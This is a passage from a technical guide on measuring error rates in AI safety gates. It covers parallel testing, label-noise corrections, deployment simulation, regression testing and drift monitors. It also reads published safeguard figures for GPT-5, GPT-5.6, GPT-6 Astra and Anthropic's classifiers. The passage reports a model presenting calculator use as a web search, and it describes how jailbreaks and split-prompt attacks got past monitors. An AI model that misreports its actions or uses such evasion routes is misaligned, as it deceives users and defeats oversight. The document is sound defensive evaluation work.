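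A team that had tested only the written examples would have chosen the wrong detector for real memories. The judge recognised blatant hearsay such as "rumor has it" but passed bad real memories that sounded plausible. Both sets were small, with 26 bad memories in the written set and 20 in the real one. The gate's thresholds were set partly using the real memories, so its 95% is probably too high. But the judge missed 14 of the 20 real cases, which is hard to explain by chance.

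Faults uncovered by audits and complaints make better test cases than invented ones, though they leave out the kinds nobody has noticed. The team should also report recall separately for each kind of planted fault, because overall recall depends on the proportion of each kind.

### Running a new gate in parallel

Before replacing a gate, a team can run the new one on the same traffic without letting it act. The old gate still decides what happens to each item, and reviewers check the items on which the two disagree. This shows which gate catches more faults, even though nobody knows how many both miss:

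new recall / old recall = faults caught by the new gate / faults caught by the old gate

If the new gate catches 970 faults and the old one 950, the new gate's recall is about 2% higher in relative terms, whatever the total number of faults. Running the two gates in parallel on real traffic also gives a good estimate of the new gate's false-positive rate. When faults are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the false-positive rate is close to the share of items flagged.

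The comparison requires both gates to receive the item before any correction. Reviewers also shouldn't know which gate flagged it. If the gates disagree too often to check every case, a random sample of each kind of disagreement is enough.

MagicSchool's evaluators similarly examine real traffic after the fact and can't block anything. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day, even though the answers hadn't become worse. A gate that acted on those verdicts would have blocked most of the answers.

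Parallel running can't reveal faults that both gates miss, and it doesn't test the corrector on the new gate's flags. It also can't show how users would react to the new gate. When the old gate blocks a request, the user may reword it until it passes, so the traffic already contains attempts to get around the old gate but none to get around the new one.

### Errors in the labels

All these methods need someone to decide whether an item is faulty. As Dobi and colleagues point out, a labeller's false alarms can outnumber the real faults when faults are rare, just as a gate's can. Faults are even rarer among items that a gate has passed. If a labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of sound items, an audit of 10,000 passed items from the running example would produce about ten false faults and, on average, half a real one. Scaling this up to all the passed items gives an estimate of about 1,040 missed faults,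 which makes the gate's recall appear to be 48% instead of 95%.

The usual remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

where r is the labeller's recall and f is its false-positive rate. It works well when faults are common. In the audit above, it requires an extremely precise value of f. With the true value of 0.1%, the formula gives about 50 missed faults on average. If the team thinks f is 0.09%, it gets about 149, and if it thinks f is 0.11%, it gets a negative number. Measuring f to within 0.005 percentage points would take about 1.5 million sound items with known labels.

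Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both of the labeller's error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their formula weights the uncertainty in each rate by the square of the share of items that rate applies to. When faults are rare, nearly all of the uncertainty from the labeller comes from f, its error rate on sound items, so a team should spend most of its calibration effort on sound items. The method still works if the mix of faulty and sound items changes, as long as the labeller's error rates on each kind stay the same. They may not stay the same for passed items, because the faults that get past a gate are often subtle, and the labeller may miss more of them too.

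*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the labeller is weak. If r is 60% and f is 40%, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by five. In the extreme case, Zhang and colleagues' gate flagged nothing and missed every known defect, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts with the fault rate in a human-labelled sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the automated labeller's results on the sample and on the full data. In the running example, a human-labelled sample of 10,000 passed items would usually contain one fault or none, which gives little basis for a starting rate.

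Some teams only need to show that the fault rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit for the labeller's errors. If the true rate must be below α, the labeller's flag rate must be below f + (r − f) · α, with an allowance for chance. This doesn't solve the problem for very rare faults. Even if our labeller examined all 989,060 passed items, it would wrongly flag about 989 of them, give or take 62 by chance, and that variation is larger than the number of actual faults.

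Having people recheck every item that the labeller flags as faulty takes much less work, since the audit of 10,000 has only ten or eleven such items. Pinterest does something similar when its measured rate jumps, sending experts the detections that most influence the result. MagicSchool had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures that its evaluators had reported over six months, and the second model failed to confirm 94% of them. Rechecking positives doesn't recover the faults that the labeller missed, so the team also needs to estimate the labeller's recall.

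People make labelling errors too. When Kwon relabelled 40 memories without seeing the first labels, only 28 labels matched. Cases like these need a written rule for what counts as a fault, and preferably a second reviewer.

### Simulating a deployment

Before releasing a new model, a developer can estimate how often it will produce faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model, the grader, labels every reply. After the release, the same grader labels real replies so that the researchers can check the forecast.

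OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a safety report, applies the method to the model GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecasts that 8.6 in 100,000 replies will violate the harassment policy. OpenAI reports that the simulation had a median error of 1.2-fold, so a typical estimate was about 20% too high or 17% too low.

OpenAI obtained the 1.2-fold figure by having the previous model, GPT-5.5, answer its own past conversations again and comparing the results with its original replies. This tests how well the simulation reproduces a known deployment, but the figure isn't the forecast error for GPT-5.6, whose users may bring different requests. OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

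Forecasts for other models had larger errors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across several releases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator and present the result as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it did so in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real software.

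They also compared the simulation with the simple assumption that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of fault, but not more accurate overall. It did better on large changes, where accuracy matters more. Frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the simulation was closer for eight of those.

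A forecast can match the later measurement even if both are wrong, because the same grader produces both. If the grader misses half of all violations, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate.

The simulation estimates the rate of violations in the model's output before any filtering. GPT-5.6 Sol runs with classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer, so fewer violations should reach users than forecast. In the error equation, the forecast estimates the base rate, e0, not the residual error rate, e1.

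A team could extend the method to its whole pipeline by running the gate and corrector on the simulated replies. Suppose it simulates 100,000 replies at the running example's base rate. About 100 are faulty, and the gate catches 95. The grader labels every reply, including those the gate passes, so there is no verification bias. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of sound replies, people have to recheck about 200 flagged items to remove the false detections. The 95% confidence interval for the gate's recall would then run from about 89% to 98%, far narrower than a random audit of 10,000 passed items could give. But if the grader tends to miss the same faults as the gate, the recall estimate will be too high, as with any second detector.

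OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. To measure rarer behaviour, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting the estimates for the oversampling. They caution that this won't reveal failures that depend on a new model's abilities if the old conversations never call for those abilities.

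## Finding the stage to improve and retesting after a change

Once a team has estimated the five rates, it can calculate which part of the pipeline is worth improving. One way is to replace each part in turn with a perfect one and leave the rest unchanged. In the running example, with 1,000 faults in a million items, the results are as follows:

| Replacement | Faults remaining | Sound items damaged | Bad outputs |
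|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 500 | 645 |
| Gate with perfect recall | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Corrector that repairs every fault | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Gate with no false alarms | 145 | 0 | 145 |
| Corrector that damages nothing | 145 | 0 | 145 |

If a damaged answer is as bad as a missed fault, the best targets are the gate's false alarms and the damage the corrector does to sound items. Eliminating either one saves about 500 sound items, while perfect recall removes only 45 more faults. The two savings can't be added together, because a gate without false alarms never sends the corrector a sound item to damage.

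Perfect stages are rarely available, so the team also needs to know what a small improvement is worth. The derivatives of the error equation give this:

| Improvement of one percentage point | Size of the derivative | Fewer bad outputs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Higher recall | e0 · r_p | 9 |
| Higher repair rate | e0 · r_d | 9.5 |
| Lower false-positive rate | (1 − e0) · ρ | 500 |
| Lower break rate | (1 − e0) · φ | 100 |

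The equation is linear in each rate, so each gain in the first table equals the rate's derivative times its distance from perfection. For example, the repair rate is 10 points short of perfect and its derivative is 9.5 per point, so the gain is 95. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9% would prevent about 50 bad outputs, slightly more than perfect recall would.

Each derivative depends on other rates, so two pipelines with the same gate may need different improvements. Between recall and repair, perfecting the lower rate always removes more faults. The lower rate is repair in the running example, but it was recall in the chemistry pipeline. That pipeline's recall on formation energies was 19%, and perfect recall would remove at least 65% of the original errors, while perfect repair would remove at most 4%.

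The base rate can also reverse the order. If 10% of items were faulty, perfect recall would remove 4,500 faults per million items and perfect repair 9,500, while a gate without false alarms would save 450 sound items. The relative severity of errors has a similar effect. At the original base rate, if a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a damaged answer, perfect repair is worth 19 times as much as eliminating false alarms.

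These calculations assume the corrector would repair newly caught faults as often as the ones it already receives. The team can test this by replacing the gate's decisions with human labels and sending every labelled fault to the real corrector. If the corrector repaired only 40% of the 50 faults the gate now misses, perfect recall would leave 125 faults instead of 100.

### People in place of components

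People can often supply the output of a perfect component. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used this method on an image-captioning system. A visual detector first lists words for the objects and activities in the image. A language model then writes 500 likely captions from those words without access to the image, and a reranker chooses the one that fits best.

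Online workers rated the system's captions for 1,000 images and then corrected the output of one component. They added words to the detector's list and removed others, marked captions from the language model that were implausible or badly worded, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components and had workers rate the new captions.

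| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Even a perfect reranker couldn't choose a good caption for every image, though, because most workers found none among the ten for 19.2% of the images.

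Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions to 57.1%, and correcting both objects and activities produced a smaller share than correcting objects alone (68.0% against 69.1%). Differences this small could be chance, but individual captions show how a better input can lead to a worse output. For one image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed that word, the language model wrote about a person, because a teddy bear in glasses was improbable given its training data.

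The stage with the most to gain may also be hard to fix. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied customer service agents with four stages: a query rewriter, a planner, a router that chooses which software tool to call, and a response generator. They replaced each stage's output with a stronger model's and reran the later stages. In all three agents they tested, replacing the router's output helped most. They then tried a more realistic fix, adding five examples of corrected mistakes to one stage's instructions. The table gives the change in a failure score, so negative numbers are improvements:

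| Agent's model | Examples given to the router | Examples given to the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 |

The gap between the two columns is statistically significant for the first two agents, but the rewriter's improvement over the original agent is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yoon and Kim suggest that later stages adapt to the router's usual mistakes, so correcting those mistakes disrupts the rest of the chain. But the failure score also counts the router's own mistakes, and the examples may have made its choices worse.

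A better router would still help, since supplying the correct choice improved GPT-4o mini's score by 2.0. The replacement test therefore measures how much a perfect stage would help, but the team has to test separately whether a particular fix brings the stage closer to perfect.

Removing a stage is worth testing too. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), an agent that only used tools scored 0.233 on a set of questions, while one with all the optional components scored 0.177.

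### Better components, worse systems

Improving one model can harm the models that use its output. Sometimes this happens because developers fitted the later models to the old model's errors, and retraining them solves the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) study a harder case they call a self-defeating improvement, in which an upstream model does better on its own test but a downstream model does worse even after retraining.

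They compare the downstream model with the best possible one and split the difference into three parts:

excess downstream error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the part of the error that no downstream model could avoid, given its input. It can grow if the upstream model improves on cases that don't matter downstream and gets worse on those that do. Approximation error comes from too simple a type of downstream model, such as one limited to straight decision boundaries. Estimation error comes from too little training data to find the best model of the chosen type.

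Compatibility is a further problem when there are two upstream models. If one improves by becoming more like the other, the downstream model loses information that only the old version supplied. Redundant gates can have the same problem. Suppose one gate misses 50 of 1,000 faults, another misses 100, and only five get past both. Retraining might reduce the second gate's misses to 70, but if these include 20 of the first gate's 50, then 20 faults get past both instead of five.

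Wu and colleagues demonstrated self-defeating improvements in a system for self-driving cars. One model compares the images from two cameras to estimate how far away things are, and separate detectors use its estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A new training objective reduced the first model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained two kinds of detector and measured their average precision, a score out of 100 that covers both false alarms and misses:

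| Target and detector | Training examples | With old distance model | With new distance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | All distances | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | All distances | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | All distances | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | All distances | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | Within 20 metres | 30.5 | 34.2 |
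| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | Within 20 metres | 44.1 | 46.1 |

The new distance model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in car detection to upstream error. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, so the pedestrian detectors should have benefited. But their training data also included distant pedestrians, whose positions had become noisier, which made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. Training only on nearby pedestrians removed the problem, though Point-RCNN's score only returned to about its level before the change.

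Retraining alone was therefore not enough, and the right remedy depends on which error grew. If upstream error grew, the team should change what the upstream model learns to do well. If either of the other two grew, a more flexible downstream model or better-chosen training data may help.

A gate can also fail when developers update the model it monitors. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on the internal activations of language models and set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. They then replaced the language model with a newer version without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the running example's corrector would damage about 7,550 sound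 items instead of 500.

The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. The opposite failure occurred when Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe flagged far fewer harmless prompts, but its recall fell from 74% to 37%.

Most of the large increases came from replacing a raw model with its chat version, which is a bigger change than a routine update. However, Shire and Kim also changed the input format between the two groups of tests. Using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to its target without new labels, but checking recall still requires labelled harmful prompts.

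### An upgrade that passes its own test

Suppose a team replaces the running example's gate with one that has 98% recall instead of 95% and a false-positive rate of 3% instead of 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound items, the new gate looks better. Its accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.5% and its F1 score from 0.969 to 0.975. The results for a million real items are quite different:

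| | Old gate | New gate |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 10,940 | 30,950 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Faults remaining | 145 | 118 |
| Sound items damaged | 500 | 1,499 |
| Bad outputs | 645 | 1,617 |

The upgrade removes 27 more faults but damages about 1,000 more sound items. Without the pipeline there would be 1,000 bad outputs. The pipeline produced fewer than that before the upgrade, but now it produces more. The corrector's workload also almost triples.

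The new gate would still be the right choice if a missed harm were more than 37 times as bad as a damaged answer. It would also be the right choice if the two were equally bad and the corrector damaged fewer than about 0.14% of the sound items it received. Before rejecting the gate, the team should try raising its threshold until its false-positive rate is back to 1%. If its recall is then above 95%, the gate is an improvement however the two errors are weighted, provided the repair and break rates stay the same.

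### What to rerun and what to freeze

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of test cases whenever the model version, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. For a gated pipeline, the list should also include the gate, its threshold, the corrector and any program that extracts claims. The amount of retesting depends on the change:

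| Change | Rates to measure again |
|---|---|
| Model that writes the answers | All five |
| Gate, threshold or extraction program | Recall, false-positive, repair and break rates |
| Corrector | Repair and break rates |
| Users or their requests | All five |

To test a new corrector, the team can reuse stored items the current gate flagged, unless the pipeline rechecks corrected answers. The other changes require an end-to-end rerun because they alter which items reach the corrector. A new writing model also has to answer the stored prompts, since its faults may differ from the old model's.

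The prompts, their order, the written definition of a fault and the grader should stay the same for both versions. Upgrading a grader can change the results by itself, as it did at MagicSchool. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, which counts judgments that matched the human label before the change but not after it. A team that has to replace its grader should also regrade the old pipeline's outputs with the new one.

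A frozen test set gradually stops resembling real traffic, and developers may tune the pipeline to it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, therefore recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one with different kinds of input. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses three sets, one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and one of samples from live traffic.

### Comparing the versions item by item

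The team should run both versions on the same items and count the items that only the old version gets right and those that only the new version gets right. Irankhah and Arif (2026) did this in *RAGFlip* when they replaced an old keyword search with three newer search methods. Each new method found relevant passages for more questions overall but failed on some questions that the old search had handled. On a set of financial questions, one new method fixed 184 failures but lost 28 of the old search's 306 successes.

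A failure at one stage doesn't always change the final answer. On another set of questions, only 15% to 21% of the lost searches turned a right answer into a wrong one, mostly because the language model reading the passages was already getting those questions wrong. Of the 79 questions it had answered correctly, 76 became wrong. A more accurate model would therefore probably have lost more correct answers to the same lost searches.

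Irankhah and Arif also give a confidence interval for the net gain. If the new version fixes F items and breaks R out of n, the 95% interval is

(F − R) ± 1.96 · √(F + R − (F − R)² / n)

A safety pipeline needs separate tests for faulty and sound items. Suppose the team tests the upgraded gate on 1,000 faulty items and 10,000 sound ones. Among the faulty items, 40 that used to stay faulty now come out sound, and 13 that used to come out sound now stay faulty. The net gain is 27, with an interval from 13 to 41. Among the sound items, 11 are newly damaged and one is no longer damaged, a net loss of 10, with an interval from about 3 to 17. In a million real items, that means 13 to 41 fewer faults but roughly 320 to 1,680 more damaged answers. If a fault and a damaged answer are equally bad, these 11,000 test items are enough to reject the upgrade.

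Some outputs change each time a language model is rerun, so the team should also run the old version twice and count the outputs that differ. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to use signals such as the model's confidence to predict which correct answers an update would make wrong. No signal worked best for every task and update, so prediction can't replace rerunning the items.

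*RADE* uses a quicker check that needs no labels. It measures the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, such as from an answer to a refusal. The upgraded gate would newly flag about 2% of items, or about 20 in a sample of 1,000, so reviewers could read all of them. This check misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same.

After the stored tests, the team can run the whole new version in parallel with the old one. In the *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) experiments, this exposed problems that isolated tests had missed, including some that depended on live timing. If the team then releases the new version to a few users, it should compare them with users of the old version over the same period. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic may change during such a trial, so last week's results are a poor baseline.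 *Persona Guardrail* also keeps the previous version ready so that operators can restore it.

### Noticing drift between releases

The rates can change even when nobody touches the software. The share of items that the gate flags is easy to monitor but hard to interpret. If the running example's base rate doubled to 0.2%, the flag rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.19%, and a slightly higher false-positive rate would have the same effect. Precision is more informative, because it would rise from 8.7% to 16%. A weekly review of 1,000 flagged items would then find about 160 faults instead of 87. The team can estimate the new base rate from

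e0 = flag rate · precision / r_d

This works only if recall has stayed the same. If 1,000 faults of a new kind appeared and the gate missed all of them, the flag rate and precision would hardly change. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a monitor for this problem. It uses small probes on a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, with one probe for passed items and another for blocked ones. The monitor raises an alarm when low-confidence verdicts become unusually common in either group.

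They tested it by gradually adding one new category of harm to recorded traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without any new category. The classifier had been passing 10% to 41% of the added harmful items, so missed harms made up about 1% to 5% of all traffic by the time of a typical alarm. That is at least ten times the running example's base rate, so a team worried about rare faults still needs random audits of passed items.

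After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu label new items, retrain the probes, and accept the update only if recall and wrongful blocking on separate items stay within 5 percentage points of their earlier levels. This worked within the labelling budget in 79 of 100 cases. They then made the changed traffic the monitor's new baseline. When they repeated the process with further categories, two of the later ones raised no alarm. A team should therefore keep its original baseline and compare traffic against that as well.

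The mix of flagged items can also drift while the base rate and the gate's recall stay the same. The corrector that repairs 98% of obvious faults and 18% of subtle ones has an overall repair rate of 90% when 10% of the flagged faults are subtle. If that share rises to 30%, the repair rate falls to 74%, and the running example's remaining faults rise from 145 to 297. To notice this, the team can sort a sample of flagged items by type each week and measure the repair and break rates again when the proportions change.

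## Reading the safeguard figures that AI companies publish

AI companies publish test results for the gates around their models, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new releases. The gates discussed here block help with biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. Few figures cover a whole pipeline. Before using a figure in the error equation, a reader has to find out which stages were running, which items the company tested them on and what counted as a fault.

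### Two recalls that don't multiply

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage gate for dangerous biology. A fast topic classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If the classifier flags it, a language model called the reasoning monitor checks whether the content would give dangerous help. The gate is an escalation chain because the system blocks an answer only if both stages flag it.

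| Stage | What it has to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Content that gives dangerous help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two recalls can be multiplied only if both refer to the same faults and the second covers the faults that the first stage flagged. Neither condition holds here, so their product of 80% doesn't show that one dangerous answer in five gets through.

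The topic classifier's recall is measured on biology conversations in general. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 biology conversations are dangerous. The classifier misses 400 of the 10,000, which could include all of the dangerous ones or none, so its recall on dangerous conversations could be anything from zero to 100%. That recall is probably high when people ask openly, because detailed laboratory instructions are easy to recognise as biology, and lower when people disguise the subject.

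OpenAI made the reasoning monitor's test deliberately hard by including borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The earlier version's recall on those jailbreaks would be zero by construction. The new monitor's recall on more typical dangerous content is probably above 83.8%, but the test doesn't measure by how much. Readers also can't convert the precision figures into false-positive rates without knowing the mix of items in each test.

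The product also leaves out the model's own refusals, which come before the monitor checks the answer. When specialists with relevant doctorates tried to extract forbidden content, the reasoning version of GPT-5 responded safely 92.1% of the time. It responded safely to 95.7% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. If the gate caught 80% of the unsafe answers in the specialists' test, about 1.6% of their prompts would still produce an unsafe answer that reached them. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 7.9%, because prompts that get past the model's training may also be hard for the monitor to catch. The gate also scans user messages, tool calls and final answers separately, so it has several chances to catch the same exchange.

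OpenAI had measured both stages for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and didn't repeat the tests for GPT-5 because the monitoring models were the same. But a gate's recall can change when a different model writes the answers. The company also reports a "system reliability" above 99.9% for each stage. If that is the share of checks that finish, a reader still needs to know whether the system releases or blocks an answer when its check doesn't finish.

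### What attackers achieved against GPT-5

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, can cover all the layers at once. OpenAI reports several campaigns against GPT-5's biological safeguards:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 contractors with biology doctorates | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful information |
| Participants on Gray Swan's testing platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports |
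| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 80 hours | Partial bypasses and one possible full bypass, with much worse answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not given | Several bypasses of the model's refusals, one of which evaded every layer |

According to OpenAI, the monitor would have blocked all three of the contractors' useful answers. For the Gray Swan reports, the company sorted the attacks into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and the other two weren't real violations. Even if the 58 were a random sample, blocking all of them would support a blocking rate of only about 95%, so around 14 of the 277 might still have got through.

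The words "would have been blocked" suggest that OpenAI applied the monitor's verdict after the attack. If so, these attackers could not adapt to it. The UK institute had more help, including the monitor's design and written reasoning, and found a way past every layer. OpenAI was patching that weakness when it published the card. It argues that anyone developing the attack in practice would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. Account bans are therefore another layer, which a test of single answers doesn't measure.

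### The assembled monitor in GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the recall of the two-stage monitor as a whole, so readers no longer need to combine figures for each stage. The company had also added classifiers that read the internal activations of two of the three GPT-5.6 models. The classifiers can pause an answer until another check clears or blocks it. The test set again consisted of difficult cases, some from real traffic, some from the company's investigators and some synthetic.

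| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These figures cover the whole gate but leave out the model's refusals. They also allow a check for shared misses. Suppose the overall figure counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer, and that all three figures cover the same conversations. We can then compare the reported joint miss rate with the rate under independence and with the upper bound:

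| Domain | If misses are independent | Reported | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1.3% | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 5.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |

On that reading, the prompt check missed nearly every cyber case that the answer check missed. Scanning prompts added less than one percentage point to recall, though it may still save time by stopping some requests early.

OpenAI gives no precision or false-positive rate with these recalls. It says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It also says they can hinder harmless users. The tenfold rise in blocking could come from a better gate or just a lower threshold.

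The company trains the model's biological refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". That is a sensible aim, but Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and their programs still had failures in common, so the company would have to measure how often the refusals and classifiers fail on the same requests.

One of OpenAI's experiments did cover the whole system. OpenAI used an automated search to find universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

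The final zero applies to one attack that the engineers had already studied. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests, often within hours, and these jailbreaks seemed to preserve the model's abilities. Unlike real attackers, its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts as they worked. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

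### One layer and several layers in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company ran its main jailbreak tests without the production safeguards, so they measure only one layer. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. On high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%. The comparison favours Astra, because other models had written these attacks to defeat earlier GPT models. To test whether Astra's training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used for training.

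OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement from two days earlier, gives the same cyber figures. It puts them in a list of safeguards that also includes monitoring, so a reader could easily mistake them for results of the full system.

Another of the model-only tests gives an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The same measure would suit whole pipelines. A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

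For the assembled system, OpenAI reports results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra with safeguards on biology requests it had labelled harmful or benign:

| System | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

These figures are close to the recall and false-positive rate that the error equation uses for a pipeline that refuses flagged requests. Astra refused more harmful requests but also nearly five times as many benign ones. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, the change would stop 167 more harmful requests and refuse about 37,000 more benign ones per million requests. It would be worthwhile if answering a harmful request were more than about 220 times as bad as refusing a benign one.

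Help with a biological weapon easily exceeds that ratio, but not every request labelled harmful is that serious. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio pointed out that the answers the system gives when it doesn't refuse can vary greatly in risk. The test also counts an evasive answer as a refusal if a panel of models judges that it doesn't really answer the question. Its benign requests may be harder than ordinary biology questions, so 4.7% isn't an estimate of how often users are refused needlessly.

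Red-teaming of the whole system gave mixed results. OpenAI says four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which require an attack to elicit forbidden behaviour without reducing the model's abilities. In its own searches, the company found new techniques for getting the model to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them.

None of these figures estimates how many harmful answers reach users in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's deployment simulations don't either, because they forecast only the base rate.

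### Four designs tested as whole systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports whole-system tests of four safeguard designs for Anthropic's Claude models. The gates block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The oldest design has one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got around it by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read alone. The next design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. In the first two-stage version, a smaller classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. In the latest version, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides those cases.

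| Design | Relative cost | Ordinary queries flagged | Red-team queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 |

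A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer a model without safeguards would give. The rates measure the model and its gate together, because an attack counts only if the protected system produces those answers.

The first two-stage version used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of three to an updated second-stage classifier and better engineering, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The small classifier ran on all traffic and used about 77% of the two-stage version's compute. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute removed that part, and nearly halving the escalated traffic reduced the rest. Together, these changes account for the fall from 27.8% to 3.5%.

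The latest version flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month of parallel running. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025. But their own version of that older design flagged only 0.073%, and the two designs in between flagged less than the latest one. Because the flag rate includes correct flags, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, or 500 harmless queries in a million. The flag rate doesn't measure recall.

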